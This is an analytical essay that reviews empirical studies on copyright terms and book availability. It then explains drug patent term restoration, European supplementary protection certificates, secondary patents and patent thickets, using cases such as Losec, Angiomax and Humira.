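Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, estimated what readers and publishers gained or lost from the extension, using the ten bestselling novels of each year from 1910 to 1936. The American Economic Association's summary, *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books* (2019), reports that copyrighted titles had 26 fewer editions in 2013 than similar titles in the public domain, and that books without copyright were about 27 per cent cheaper. Reimers concluded that readers lost significantly more than copyright holders gained. Most of the gain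 from a shorter term would come from orphan works, which stay out of print because nobody can identify their owners. For blockbusters such as *All Quiet on the Western Front*, she found that the copyright holder gained more than readers lost.

Two other studies found that books were less available under copyright. Christopher Buccafusco and Heald (2013), in *Do Bad Things Happen When Works Enter the Public Domain?*, found more audiobooks of public-domain bestsellers from 1913–22 than of copyrighted ones from 1923–32. Listeners judged the professional recordings of both to be of similar quality. Jacob Flynn, Rebecca Giblin and François Petitjean (2019), in *What Happens When Books Enter the Public Domain?*, studied which e-books libraries could obtain in Australia, New Zealand, the United States and Canada. Because copyright terms differed between these countries, they could compare the availability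 of the same title with and without copyright, so differences between books could not explain the result.

### Copyrighted novels sell more copies

Liebowitz (2023), in *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?*, counted the books people bought, whereas all the studies above count what publishers offer. He used BookScan, which collects sales data from shops and online retailers covering about 85 per cent of the American market for printed books, to compare sales of novels that were among the ten bestsellers of each year from 1895 to 1950. In 2004 the average copyrighted title sold 8,799 copies, 3.8 times the 2,320 sold by the average public-domain title. The median copyrighted title sold 178 copies, and the median public-domain title sold seven or eight.

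He also found out why the directory had given such a different impression. In his own sample, 76 per cent of the public-domain titles were listed as in print, compared with 55 per cent of the copyrighted ones. But only 41 per cent of the public-domain titles sold a single copy that year, against 48 per cent of the copyrighted titles, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. Some firms print a book only when a customer orders it, so listing an edition costs them almost nothing, and a public-domain novel can have dozens of editions that nobody buys. One such firm, Kessinger, had 310 editions in the sample and sold no copies of any in 2004.

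Liebowitz thinks the most likely explanation for the higher sales is that owners promote their books because they keep the proceeds. He acknowledges that his evidence is indirect, since he did not measure promotion. The evidence weighs against an alternative explanation Reimers suggested, that free copies online drew readers away from printed public-domain novels. E-books hardly existed in 2004, and the sales gap did not widen as they spread. Nagaraj and Reimers later found, in *Digitization and the Market for Physical Works*, that free scans from Google Books increased sales of the printed versions.

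A more serious possibility is that the copyrighted novels were simply more popular, and Heald's figures give some reason to suspect this. By 1965, the five biggest sellers among his enduring novels from 1923–32 had sold 20.3 million copies. The five biggest from 1913–22 had sold 7.4 million, despite having had about fifteen more years to sell. Copyright cannot explain that gap, because both groups were still under copyright in 1965. Heald's lists differ from Liebowitz's, so this does not refute Liebowitz's later study, but it shows how much a few famous titles can distort a comparison.

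Liebowitz's own appendix gives similar evidence. When he compared only books published close to 1923, where the two groups should be most alike, the public-domain titles sold more copies in each of the four years he examined, for every range up to 1917–28. The copyrighted titles sold more only when he widened the range to 1916–29, which added the first very large seller to their group. He gives more weight to the logarithms of sales, which limit the influence of such books, and on that measure copyrighted titles led in every range.

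Logarithms are a reasonable way to describe a typical title, but they are less suitable for judging how many readers gain or lose, because the top 5 per cent of these old novels account for 84 per cent of the copies sold. The data show that the typical copyrighted bestseller outsold the typical public-domain one, and that counts of editions exaggerate how well the public domain serves buyers, but they don't establish that copyright multiplies sales by four.

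### Who gains from the higher sales?

Reimers had no publisher's sales figures for individual titles on Amazon, so she estimated sales from changes in their sales rank. *The Effects of Intellectual Property on the Market for Existing Creative Works* (Reimers 2013), an early draft of her article, describes recording each edition's rank every hour and counting an improvement as roughly one sale. This works for a book that sells a few copies a week but not for one that sells dozens a day, because many sales can produce a single improvement in rank.

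Liebowitz put BookScan's figures into Reimers's model and left the rest unchanged. Reimers had estimated the combined yearly benefit to readers and publishers at $12,532 for a public-domain title and $8,010 for a copyrighted one. With the new figures, the estimates became $18,461 and $28,664, respectively. A later comment with the same title as her article, *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, also reverses her conclusion and adds that she overstated free downloads. The comment uses her model and data, so it checks her study rather than providing a new test. Reimers does not appear to have published a reply.

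Although BookScan's figures reverse the total, readers in the model are still better off when the copyright ends. They get $18,461 from a public-domain title, almost three times the $6,287 they get from a copyrighted one. The remaining $22,377 of the copyrighted title's $28,664 is profit. Liebowitz argues, however, that the model overstates the value of free digital copies. Whether society gains from the extension depends on whether a dollar of the owner's profit counts as much as a dollar lost by readers, and on how much of that profit the owner spends on promotion, which none of these studies measured.

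The evidence on prices fits this. Liebowitz found that Reimers's 27 per cent price difference mostly disappeared once he excluded used books and adjusted for page count. Yet in his own data copyrighted editions cost about 20 per cent more, and about 50 per cent more among the best-selling quarter of editions, which made up nearly all sales.

Britain's Act of 1814 lengthened copyright, and it added more years to books by dead authors than to books by living ones, because living authors could already claim a second term under the previous law. In *Dead Poets' Property* (2018), Xing Li, Megan MacGarvie and Petra Moser compared the two groups and found that the larger extension raised prices by about 43 per cent relative to the smaller one. One explanation is that publishers start with a high price and lower it as expiry approaches, so a longer term delays cheap editions. Liebowitz doubts that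 the figure applies to modern markets, because the main buyers of books at that time were commercial lending libraries.

### What editions and sales both leave out

An edition listed in a directory shows that a publisher may sell a book, and a sale shows that somebody bought a new printed copy. Neither measure counts readers who borrow the book or download it for free, or the films and sequels that people would have made if they had not needed permission. Reimers's draft reports that readers downloaded the average title from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, far more often than Amazon sold it. Liebowitz explicitly leaves out the films and sequels, although they were half of the economists' objection to the Act.

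Results for novels may not carry over to other works either. In a later study, Heald found almost all the popular songs of 1923–32 on iTunes, but fewer than 40 per cent of the popular books from those years as e-books, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship. All of these works were under copyright, so record companies evidently found old songs worth reissuing more often than publishers did old books.

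The studies that compare books on either side of 1923 also start from bestsellers, the books most likely to be worth an owner's investment. Heald quotes a count by Landes and Posner, who found that 174 of the 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930 were still in print in 2001. The argument about investment fails for the other 98 per cent, because their owners were not investing in them. Landes and Posner accepted this, and proposed that owners should have to renew a copyright periodically to keep it, with no limit on the number of renewals. That would release into the public domain the orphan works from which Reimers expected most of the benefit. It would also make copyright perpetual for the works that people most want to read, so their owners would no longer need to ask Congress for more time.

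## How does patent term restoration work?

An American drug company can regain lost patent time by filing an application, whereas copyright owners had to return to Congress each time they wanted a longer term. In 1984, Congress wrote a permanent formula for restoring patent time into the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act, usually known as the Hatch-Waxman Act. The same Act made it far easier for other companies to copy a drug once its patents had expired.

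### The exchange of 1984

USPTO's *Patent Term Extension for Delays at other Agencies under 35 U.S.C. 156* (2024), a chapter of the agency's manual for patent examiners, explains that before the Act, the need for regulatory approval distorted a drug's patent term at both ends. At the beginning, the holder had a patent but could not sell the drug until the FDA approved it. Feldman (2023), in *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing*, quotes Waxman telling the House that, by the industry's own testimony, drugs had an average of eight to ten years of patent life left when they were approved. US patents then lasted seventeen years from grant, and the term changed to twenty years from filing in 1995.

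At the end of the patent term, a generic company could not begin the tests the FDA required until the patent had expired, because making and testing a patented drug counted as infringement. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Roche v Bolar* (1984), after Bolar imported the ingredient in one of Roche's sleeping pills to start testing early. The generic company also had to run its own clinical trials, and few patients would volunteer when they might receive a sugar pill instead of a drug already known to work. Brand companies therefore kept their monopoly for some time after the patent expired.

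The Act let patent holders regain part of the time lost before approval. It also let generic companies make and test a patented drug before the patent expired, provided they did so to prepare an application to the FDA. They could file a short application that relied on the brand company's evidence of safety and effectiveness, and had only to show that their copy was bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the same ingredient to the body at the same rate and in the same amount. A generic could therefore be ready for sale on the day the patent expired.

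The Act was a compromise in which brand companies lost the unofficial extra years of exclusivity they had before generics reached the market, and generic companies accepted later expiry dates. The Act also created the five-year exclusivity for new chemical entities.

### How much time a patent regains

The rule is in section 156 of the federal patent statute, the U.S. Code's *Extension of patent term*. It divides the time before approval into two periods. Testing begins when the company may first try the drug in people and ends when it applies for permission to sell it. Review runs from that application to approval. The basic formula is:

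restored time = half the testing period + the whole review period

Only time after the patent's grant counts toward the extension. Feldman explains that this rule stops a company from delaying its patent to claim credit for testing it had already done. The formula also excludes time when the company did not pursue approval with "due diligence", and anyone may petition the government to investigate. The diligence rule hardly matters in practice, since Feldman reports only one extension that officials shortened for lack of diligence, and in that case the applicant had volunteered the information.

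Restoration is then limited to five years, and it cannot extend the patent beyond fourteen years after the drug's approval. A patent with more than fourteen years left at approval keeps its remaining term but gets no extension.

Suppose a company files for a patent in year 0, and the patent would expire in year 20. After the patent is granted, the company spends five years on testing and the FDA spends one year on review, so the formula gives an extension of 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 years. If approval comes in year 12, the patent has eight years left, and the extension raises that to 11.5. The extension is within both limits, so the patent expires 23.5 years after filing.

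If approval comes in year 9 instead, the patent has eleven years left, and adding 3.5 years would bring that to 14.5. The fourteen-year ceiling cuts the restored time to three years, so the patent expires at the end of year 23.

For patents granted since the Act became law, the extension cannot exceed five years, however long testing and FDA review take. The formula alone can give a longer extension. For the circulation drug Trental, it turned 9.5 years of testing and review into a 6.8-year extension, according to a court opinion reproduced by Law.co. The parties in that case disputed which limits applied to the drug.

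Only the first approved product with a given active ingredient qualifies for restoration, so a new tablet containing an old drug does not. The holder may extend only one patent for each regulatory review, and may extend it only once. Feldman records two exceptions in her sample, Lyrica and Differin, whose makers had filed several applications for the same drug and received the approvals on the same day.

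Restoration is open to patents on an active ingredient and on methods of using or making it, although Feldman describes it as open only to patents on the ingredient. The holder chooses which patent to extend. Suppose the company whose drug won approval in year 12 also has a patent on the approved use, filed in year 3 and granted before testing began. Extending that patent would move its expiry from year 23 to year 26, but the patent on the ingredient would then expire in year 20. The company would have to choose between three and a half more years of broad protection after year 20 and three more years of narrow protection after year 23.

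During the added years, an extended patent covers only the approved product and its approved uses, even if the original patent claimed more. The patent office's manual cites *Biogen v Banner* (2020), in which an appeals court held that the extension covered a drug's active ingredient and its salts and esters, which are chemical variants of it. The extension did not cover the substance the body converts the drug into, although the original patent had claimed that substance too.

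A patent may also be about to expire while the FDA is still reviewing the drug. Since 1993 the patent office has been able to extend such a patent by up to a year at a time, as many as five times for most drugs.

### Delays at the patent office

A separate rule, patent term adjustment, makes up for delay at the patent office itself, for example when an examiner takes more than three years to grant a patent. It adds roughly a day for each day of excess delay, minus any delay the applicant caused. It applies to inventions of every kind and has no five-year limit.

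The patent office counts the adjustment first, because section 156 measures restoration from an expiry date that already includes it. If the patent in the example had earned a one-year adjustment, it would expire in year 21 without restoration. The drug approved in year 12 would gain the full year, and its protection would end after 24.5 years. The drug approved in year 9 would gain nothing from the adjustment. Its patent would have twelve years left at approval and could regain only two before reaching the ceiling, so it would still expire in year 23.

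### Europe's supplementary protection certificate

The European counterpart is the supplementary protection certificate (SPC), a separate right that begins when the patent expires. Its purpose, as Bird & Bird's *No supplementary protection certificate for second medical use* describes it, is to compensate partly for the time between filing the patent and the drug's first authorisation in the European Union. The SPC lasts for that time minus five years, with a maximum of five:

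SPC = (first EU authorisation − patent filing) − 5 years

A drug authorised in year 12 would get a seven-year extension, but the limit reduces it to five years. A drug authorised in year 9 gets four years. The table compares these results with the American ones.

| | Approval in year 12 | Approval in year 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent life left at approval | 8 years | 11 years |
| US restoration | 3.5 years | 3 years |
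| US protection ends | Year 23.5 | Year 23 |
| US protection after approval | 11.5 years | 14 years |
| European SPC | 5 years | 4 years |
| European protection ends | Year 25 | Year 24 |
| European protection after approval | 13 years | 15 years |

The European formula is simpler because it does not depend on how the company spent its time. A company that shelved a molecule for three years receives the same SPC as one that spent those years on trials. If a drug is authorised between five and ten years after the patent filing, the patent and SPC together protect it for fifteen years after authorisation, so a year's delay within that period postpones sales without shortening the protection. After year ten, each further year of delay shortens the protection by a year.

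The American ceiling can have a similar effect. If the drug approved in year 9 had needed another year of testing, it would still have had fourteen years of protection after approval. When a drug is below both the ceiling and the five-year limit, the company loses six months of protection for a further year of testing and none for a further year of review.

### How often companies use restoration, and what follows

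Feldman studied 236 drugs that had been on the market for at least ten years and on which the American public health programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent at least $10 million in 2019. The makers of 139 of them, or 59 per cent, had obtained an extension, averaging 3.1 years. Of the remaining 97 drugs, 70 were ineligible because their patents already had at least fourteen years left at approval. The other 27 appear to have been eligible, so roughly five in six eligible drugs received an extension. Feldman expects the share to be lower among less profitable drugs, whose makers have less to gain.

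She then compared the expiry of each drug's main patent, including any extension, with the expiry of the last patent or regulatory exclusivity listed for it.

| Average for each group | With an extension | Without an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to expiry of the main patent | 11.3 years | 17.1 years |
| Share of drugs with later protection | 91% | 51% |
| Length of later protection, where there was any | 7.8 years | 5.5 years |
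| Approval to expiry of the last right | 18.4 years | 19.7 years |

Of the 139 drugs with an extension, 127 remained protected after the extension ended, usually by secondary patents. Feldman argues that this defeats the compromise of 1984, in which Congress expected protection to end no more than fourteen years after approval. She cites a House committee that rejected a proposal to let companies extend secondary patents as well, reasoning that these patents often represented a smaller advance. She recommends limiting the secondary patents and exclusivities that can prolong a drug's monopoly once the drug has received an extension.

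Her history supports a narrower conclusion. Congress decided that taxpayers and patients should not pay for the extension of a secondary patent, but section 156 doesn't prevent such a patent from running its full term, and the fourteen-year ceiling limits only the extension. The figures therefore show that the end of a restored patent doesn't reliably indicate when generics may enter, which matters a great deal to patients, but they don't show that companies broke the terms of the exchange.

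Feldman also writes that companies with extensions are more desperate for further protection. Much of the difference between the two groups may come from how long their main patents had left. A patent filed around the time of approval expires about twenty years later, so it would outlast a main patent with 11.3 years left by almost nine years, but one with 17.1 years left by only about three. Also, where a drug without an extension had no listed patent on its active ingredient, Feldman treated a patent on its formulation as the main one, which makes later protection look rarer and shorter for drugs without extensions.

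The study measures when legal rights expire, but a generic may arrive sooner if its maker defeats a patent in court or agrees an earlier date with the patent holder. This affects the cost estimate most. Feldman puts the cost of the later protection at $53.6 billion if generics are 31 per cent cheaper than the brand, and at $164.1 billion if they are 95 per cent cheaper. Both figures assume that no generic enters before the last right expires and that spending stays at its 2019 level. She notes elsewhere that generic companies win most challenges to secondary patents that they pursue to the end, so even the lower figure may be less conservative than she suggests.

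### Two disputes over the approval date

In both systems, the amount of time added depends on the approval date. Astra (now AstraZeneca) gave patent offices a misleading date for Losec, an ulcer drug that became one of the world's best-selling medicines. When Europe introduced SPCs in 1993, drugs already on sale qualified only if they were first authorised in the European Community after a cutoff date, which was 1 January 1988 for Germany and Denmark. France had authorised Losec in April 1987. From June 1993, Astra applied for SPCs in several countries and gave the date as March 1988.

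The later date would have made Losec eligible in Germany and Denmark. In other countries it would have lengthened the SPC by about eleven months, because the formula counts the time up to first authorisation. The company argued that a drug was not effectively authorised until the authorities had published its price, which happened in Luxembourg in March 1988. This was not an absurd reading of a new law, but the company had not told the patent offices that it was relying on that interpretation.

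The European Commission fined AstraZeneca €60 million in 2005, partly for these applications and partly for withdrawing Losec's marketing authorisations in some countries to obstruct competitors. The EU's General Court reduced the fine to €52.5 million in 2010, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2012. The ruling means a dominant company can break competition law by giving a patent office misleading information that is liable to win it an exclusive right, even if it didn't mean to deceive. But the Commission's decision came twelve years after the applications, so a company considering the same tactic might still have thought it worth the risk.

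A patent holder has sixty days to apply for restoration once its drug is approved. The FDA approved Angiomax, The Medicines Company's drug for preventing blood clots during heart procedures, on the evening of Friday 15 December 2000. The patent office counted that day as the first of the sixty, so the period ended on 12 February 2001. The company applied on 14 February, and the office refused the extension. The patent was due to expire in March 2010, and the restoration would have extended it to December 2014.

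The company lobbied Congress for years to excuse the mistake, and opponents nicknamed one proposal the Dog Ate My Homework Act. In 2010 a federal judge ruled in the company's favour, reasoning that an approval sent after working hours could count from the next business day. A generic drug maker tried to overturn the ruling. Congress then wrote the judge's approach into the America Invents Act of September 2011, a general reform of patent law. An approval that the FDA sends after 4.30 p.m. Eastern Time now counts from the next business day. For Angiomax that day was Monday 18 December, which moved the deadline to 15 February, one day after the company had applied.

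The patent office's manual describes the provision as a clarification and does not mention Angiomax. The company had a reasonable case, since it had lost the time to testing and review and missed the deadline by two days. But the refusal had stood for nine years, and generic companies had good reason to prepare for 2010. The outcome resembles that of Watt's Act of 1775, although that Act named its beneficiary.

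### Recent rulings on SPCs

European disputes are more often about whether a drug qualifies for an SPC at all. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists four conditions. A patent in force must protect the product, regulators must have authorised it as a medicine, it must not already have had an SPC, and the authorisation must be its first. Courts have had to decide what makes a product new enough to meet the last two.

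In *Santen* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could not obtain an SPC for a new use of an active ingredient that already had an authorisation. This stops a company from restarting the calculation whenever it finds that an old drug treats another disease, but it also denies compensation for the trials needed to prove the new use. According to Bird & Bird's *CJEU to revisit Santen doctrine*, Germany's Federal Patent Court asked the Court of Justice in January 2026 whether the same rule applies to veterinary medicines. Mondaq's *Santen revisited* frames the question as whether an animal medicine can have a "first" authorisation when doctors may already prescribe the same product to people.

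Combination products raise the question of whether one patent can support a second, longer SPC. Suppose a company files a patent in year 0 and obtains authorisation for ingredient A in year 7 and for a tablet combining A with an older drug, B, in year 10. The SPC for A lasts two years and ends in year 22. If the tablet can have its own SPC under the same patent, that SPC lasts five years and ends in year 25. Merck Sharp & Dohme had obtained second SPCs of this kind, and Mondaq's *CJEU decision concerning SPCs for combination products* reports that courts in Finland and Ireland asked whether they were valid.

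The Court of Justice answered this question in *Teva and Teva Finland* (2024). According to the passage quoted in Carpmaels & Ransford's *CJEU confirms guidance on Articles 3(a) and 3(c)*, an earlier SPC for A does not by itself rule out another for A and B together, even if B was already known when the company filed the patent. But the court also held that the combination must form part of the invention, not merely be named in the patent. This is difficult to show if the patent discloses only A and adds that doctors could give it with B.

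The order of approval can matter as well. In March 2026 Britain's High Court dismissed an appeal by Laboratorios Leon Farma, which wanted an SPC for a single ingredient that regulators had previously authorised only in combinations. According to Carpmaels & Ransford's *Case update (UK): Laboratorios Leon Farma SA v The Comptroller-General Of Patents*, the judgment is likely to affect other companies that begin with a combination and later seek approval for one of its ingredients. Another question sent to the Court of Justice, reproduced in IPPT's *Preliminary question*, is whether lisdexamfetamine, a drug derived from dexamfetamine, counts as a separate product. If a chemical derivative of an older drug is a new product, it can qualify for its own SPC.

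### Reforms in Europe

National patent offices grant SPCs country by country, and companies may have to fight over the same drug in several courts, as in the Merck cases. Under a pending reform, a single EU office would examine applications, and companies could obtain one SPC covering many countries. The legislative tracker BILL reports that this unitary SPC would keep the five-year limit. Negotiations have been slow. The Council of the EU's *Supplementary Protection Certificates (SPCs)* (2025) reports that Denmark put the subject on the agenda of seven working-party meetings during its presidency. In 2026, governments were still discussing which countries a unitary SPC would cover.

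Europe has also moved further towards the American rule on testing before expiry. EU governments and the European Parliament have approved a reform of medicines law that widens the "Bolar exemption", named after the American case. Generic companies may already run trials while a drug is protected, and the reform will also let them bid for public contracts before the patent or SPC expires (Baker McKenzie, *EU Pharma Package*, 2025). The aim, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions*, is to have generics ready on the first day after protection ends. The reform keeps the six-month SPC extension for companies that study their drugs in children.

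A separate 2019 exception lets generic companies manufacture a drug for export while its SPC is running and, shortly before the SPC ends, stockpile limited amounts for sale in Europe. The Court of Justice is now considering the limits of the export right. *SPC Manufacturing Waiver* (2026), from the brand-name drug companies' association EFPIA, sets out the industry's position on the case.

The most contested proposal is part of the Biotech Act that the European Commission put forward on 16 December 2025. It would add twelve months to the SPC for certain new biotechnology medicines, raising the maximum from five years to six, according to Clifford Chance's *European Biotech Act eyes extension of supplementary protection certificates* (2026). A qualifying drug authorised in year 12 would keep its protection until year 26 instead of year 25.

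Copenhagen Economics' *The value and cost of a Supplementary Protection Certificate extension in Europe* describes SPCs as a way to offset regulatory delay. The extra year is hard to justify on that basis for a drug authorised in year 9, which already gets fifteen years of protection after authorisation and would get sixteen. It is easier to defend as a subsidy for European biotechnology, although patients and health services would pay for it through higher prices. EU Reporter calls the extra year one of the most contested parts of the proposal. Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026) reported that EU ministers were divided over it in June 2026.

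## How do later patents prolong protection of the same drug?

Restoration adds a limited number of years to a single patent, while each secondary patent has its own full term. No rule limits how many secondary patents a company may hold on one drug.

### What secondary patents cover

- A salt or crystal form. A drug's molecules can pack into different crystals or combine with different acids to form salts, which may change how well the drug dissolves or keeps. The company Salix patented crystal forms of rifaximin, an antibiotic that acts in the gut. According to Law360's *The Fed. Circ. In April* (2024), a trial court found these patents obvious, meaning that a skilled person could readily have reached them from what was already known.
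- A formulation, or the recipe for the finished medicine. Later patents on Viberzi, a tablet for irritable bowel syndrome, claim specific amounts of specific inactive ingredients, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *Allergan USA, Inc. v. MSN Laboratories Private Ltd*.
- A dose. Teva patented a schedule of three 40-milligram injections a week for its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone, which patients had previously injected every day at half that strength. American courts found the schedule obvious.
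- A new use. Researchers had first tried AZT against cancer, and by the time anyone discovered that it worked against AIDS, the compound was too old to patent. Grabowski, Brain and colleagues (2017), in *Pharmaceutical Patent Challenges*, note that a patent on the new use protected the drug and survived a challenge in court.
- A manufacturing process. Frakes and Wasserman (2026), in *Unveiling the Patent Landscape of Biologic Drugs*, cite a 2001 patent on a way of purifying antibodies from a crude mixture.
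- A delivery device. Teva holds patents on parts of its ProAir HFA asthma inhaler, including the counter that shows how many doses remain. The drug inside, albuterol, is decades old.

It makes little sense to praise or condemn secondary patents as a class, because AZT's patent protected a discovery as valuable as many new molecules, while a dose counter is a modest convenience. Some critics say that patent offices grant many secondary patents for trivial changes, and others would allow only one patent per drug. Companies reply that a secondary patent must pass the same tests as any other. In earlier work, Frakes and Wasserman compared American grants with the European Patent Office's decisions on the same inventions. The European office agreed with American grants more often for active ingredients than for secondary patents, but much of the secondary patenting seemed to reflect real innovation.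 India's patent law is stricter than either system and bars many minor variants.

### Why a later filing means a later expiry

In *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, Hemphill and Sampat (2025) studied 826 drugs approved in the United States between 1985 and 2020. On average, companies had filed the primary patents twelve years before approval and the secondary patents seven years before. If a patent lasts twenty years from filing and none of its term is restored, a primary patent filed at the average date expires eight years after approval, and a secondary patent thirteen years after.

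A company can't keep filing forever, because anything published before the filing date, including the company's own papers, counts against the application. Salix also had patents on using rifaximin for irritable bowel syndrome, but the trial court found them obvious given a 2006 journal article and a clinical trial protocol that had been on a public website since 2005.

A later patent also covers only what it claims. Suppose a company sells a twice-daily tablet, and the patent on its ingredient expires in year 20. In year 10 the company applies for a patent on a once-daily, slow-release tablet, and that patent lasts until year 30. From year 20 a generic maker may copy the old tablet, because the later patent doesn't cover it. The slow-release patent prolongs the monopoly only if doctors have moved their patients to the new tablet by then. A patent on something that every copy must contain,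 such as the only stable crystal form, is much harder to avoid.

Generic makers can often get around patents on processes and uses as well. They may find another way to make the drug, or ask the FDA to approve their copy only for the unpatented uses. Frakes and Wasserman allowed for this when they counted the patents on biologics, which are drugs made in living cells. For example, they excluded a patent on treating Alzheimer's disease with a drug approved only for breast cancer, because it could not block a copy sold for breast cancer. The average biologic still had 22.8 patents and pending applications. The average chemical drug has 3.8 in the Orange Book, the FDA's public list, although that list omits process patents.

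### Continuations and terminal disclaimers

Many of these patents do not lengthen protection. A patent application describes an invention and ends with claims, which define what others may not do. The applicant may later file a continuation, which makes new claims based on the old description and keeps the old filing date. The resulting patent therefore expires on the same day as the original, unless the term of either was lengthened to make up for delay at the patent office.

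The ordinary purpose of a continuation is to let an applicant accept a narrow patent quickly and go on arguing for a broader one. But a company that keeps an application pending for years can also study a rival's copy and write claims to cover it. Frakes and Wasserman found that 55 per cent of the patents on biologics came from continuations, compared with about 20 per cent of patents in general.

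American courts also bar an owner from patenting an obvious variant of an invention it has already patented, a rule called obviousness-type double patenting. Without this rule, the owner could gain extra years of protection for essentially the same idea, or sell the patents to different people who could each sue the same entrant. An applicant can overcome the objection with a terminal disclaimer, a promise that the later patent will expire with the earlier one and that both will stay with the same owner.

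Suppose a company files a patent on a tablet coating in year 5 and another on a slightly thicker coating in year 6. The second would normally expire in year 26, but the examiner objects and the company files a terminal disclaimer, so both expire in year 25. The company gains no time, but an entrant has two patents to defeat.

In *Ortho v Smith* (1992), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, held that an earlier patent's invalidity does not automatically invalidate a later patent linked to it by a terminal disclaimer. The disclaimer links their expiry dates, but a court must still judge each patent separately.

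Frakes and Wasserman find that about 31 per cent of the biologic patents in their database have terminal disclaimers, and suggest that close to a third of the patents may therefore represent trivial advances. That is a lot to infer from a disclaimer, because the court in *Ortho* held that filing one creates no presumption that the examiner's objection was right. Some applicants probably file one because it is cheaper than arguing with the examiner.

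### The Orange Book and the thirty-month stay

A company seeking approval for a chemical drug must tell the FDA which patents cover the drug's ingredient, formulation or approved uses. It must report any later patents within thirty days of their grant. The FDA publishes these patents in the Orange Book without checking whether they cover the drug.

A generic maker must respond to every listed patent. It can wait for the patent to expire or file a Paragraph IV challenge, which declares that the patent is invalid or that the copy does not infringe it. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it may file a challenge four years after the original drug's approval. The brand company then has forty-five days to sue. If it does, the FDA cannot approve the copy for up to thirty months, unless the generic maker wins in court sooner.

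The brand company gets this stay without having to persuade a judge that its case has merit. Hemphill and Sampat point out that the stay applies even if the patent should never have been in the Orange Book. For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, they estimate that a year's delay costs buyers $1 billion × 0.8 × 0.4 = $320 million, assuming that generics would take 80 per cent of the market at a 40 per cent discount.

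The stay does less harm when the challenge comes early. If a generic maker challenges a new chemical entity in the fifth year after its approval, the law ends the stay seven and a half years after approval. For the drug in the previous section that won approval in year 12, the stay would end in year 19.5, four years before the restored primary patent expires in year 23.5. The stay would therefore delay the generic maker only if it could have defeated the primary patent too. The stay is more valuable to a brand company whose primary patent is about to end or has already ended.

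Since 2003, a patent listed after the generic maker has applied no longer triggers a stay, but the brand company can still sue over it, and a new continuation can be the basis of another lawsuit. In an analysis described by the trade publication BioSpace, the law professor Sean Tu and colleagues call this serial litigation. Astellas has filed five rounds of lawsuits over its bladder drug Myrbetriq, and seven of the nine original challengers have settled. A lawyer at the generic maker Sandoz told BioSpace that her company had faced four waves of litigation since 2011 over one eye drug, bimatoprost. She cited an industry estimate that each round costs more than $6 million.

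Congress offered generic makers a reward for taking on these costs. The first to file a Paragraph IV challenge can earn 180 days in which no other generic challenger may enter the market. For a bestselling drug, that period can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How many weak patents can deter an entrant

Brand companies usually lose disputes over secondary patents that are litigated to a decision. Hemphill and Sampat report that they won only 32 per cent of completed cases over secondary patents, compared with 92 per cent over primary ones. Most disputes settle, so these figures don't give the odds for a typical patent, but they suggest that a 70 per cent chance of defeating a secondary patent is plausible.

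An entrant facing one such patent has good odds. If it must defeat n of them, and has an independent probability p of defeating each, its chance of defeating them all is pⁿ.

| Patents to defeat | Chance that all fall, at 70% each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% |
| 20 | 0.08% |

If court outcomes are independent and an entrant has a 70 per cent chance of defeating each of ten patents, there is still about a 97 per cent chance that at least one patent will keep it out. If early entry is worth $200 million, the chance of winning is worth $140 million against one patent but only about $5.6 million against ten, which is less than the estimated cost of one round of litigation. The entrant would need a 93 per cent chance of defeating each patent to have an even chance of defeating all ten.

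The assumption that each patent's outcome is independent is unrealistic. Continuations share a description, so an old article that invalidates one patent often threatens the others, and the same judge may hear the same witnesses on all of them. If all ten patents were certain to have the same outcome, the entrant would have a 70 per cent chance of defeating them all. If they came from two separate families of five, and all the patents in each family had the same outcome, the chance would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. For real portfolios, the chance is somewhere between these figures and those in the table.

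The entrant may also not need to defeat all ten. It can design its product around some and wait for others to expire. But a company that loses one case can draft its next continuation to avoid the weakness, so later patents may not share the flaw. A single strong patent can also be enough to keep a copy off the market. The company that overturned Salix's crystal and irritable-bowel patents still could not sell its copy of rifaximin, because it had lost on other patents covering the drug's use for a brain disorder caused by liver disease. Those patents last until 2029.

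### Humira

Humira, which treats rheumatoid arthritis, Crohn's disease and several other immune disorders, was for years the world's bestselling drug. The main American patent on it expired at the end of 2016. By then its owner, AbbVie, was accumulating further patents on matters such as how to make and administer the drug. It eventually had 132 of them, the last of which expires in 2034. These figures come from *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. AbbVie Inc* (2022), the Seventh Circuit decision that ended an antitrust suit over the drug.

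Humira is a biologic, so different rules apply to its copies, called biosimilars. The FDA could not approve one until twelve years after Humira's first sale, but that period ended around the start of 2015. Biologics have no automatic stay, so an approved biosimilar can go on sale while the patent dispute continues. The FDA had approved Amgen's biosimilar before the main patent expired.

Nobody took the risk, and Frakes and Wasserman explain why a biosimilar company rarely would. If it loses, it may owe the profits the original maker would have earned at the original price, which can be more than the biosimilar company earned from its cheaper copy. A court can triple the damages if the infringement was deliberate.

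AbbVie settled with its challengers instead. Biosimilars entered the European Union in October 2018. The settlements allowed them to enter the United States on different dates between January and December 2023, starting with Amgen's. The FDA had approved Humira at the end of 2002, so its effective term in America was about twenty years, the last six of them after the main patent expired.

Welfare-benefit plans that paid for the drug sued AbbVie and several biosimilar companies. They argued that AbbVie had monopolised the market with a patent thicket, a large set of overlapping patents that makes entry too costly or risky. They also argued that the settlements amounted to an agreement to divide the market. A trial court dismissed the case in 2020, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in August 2022.

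Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for the court, asked "what's wrong with having lots of patents?" and noted that Thomas Edison had held 1,093. The plans did not claim that AbbVie had defrauded the patent office or that all 132 patents were invalid. American law protects the right to petition the government, including by applying for patents, unless the petition is baseless, and the patent office had granted these applications. The court thought it irrelevant that the 132 patents came from only 20 original ones, because the law presumes every patent valid.

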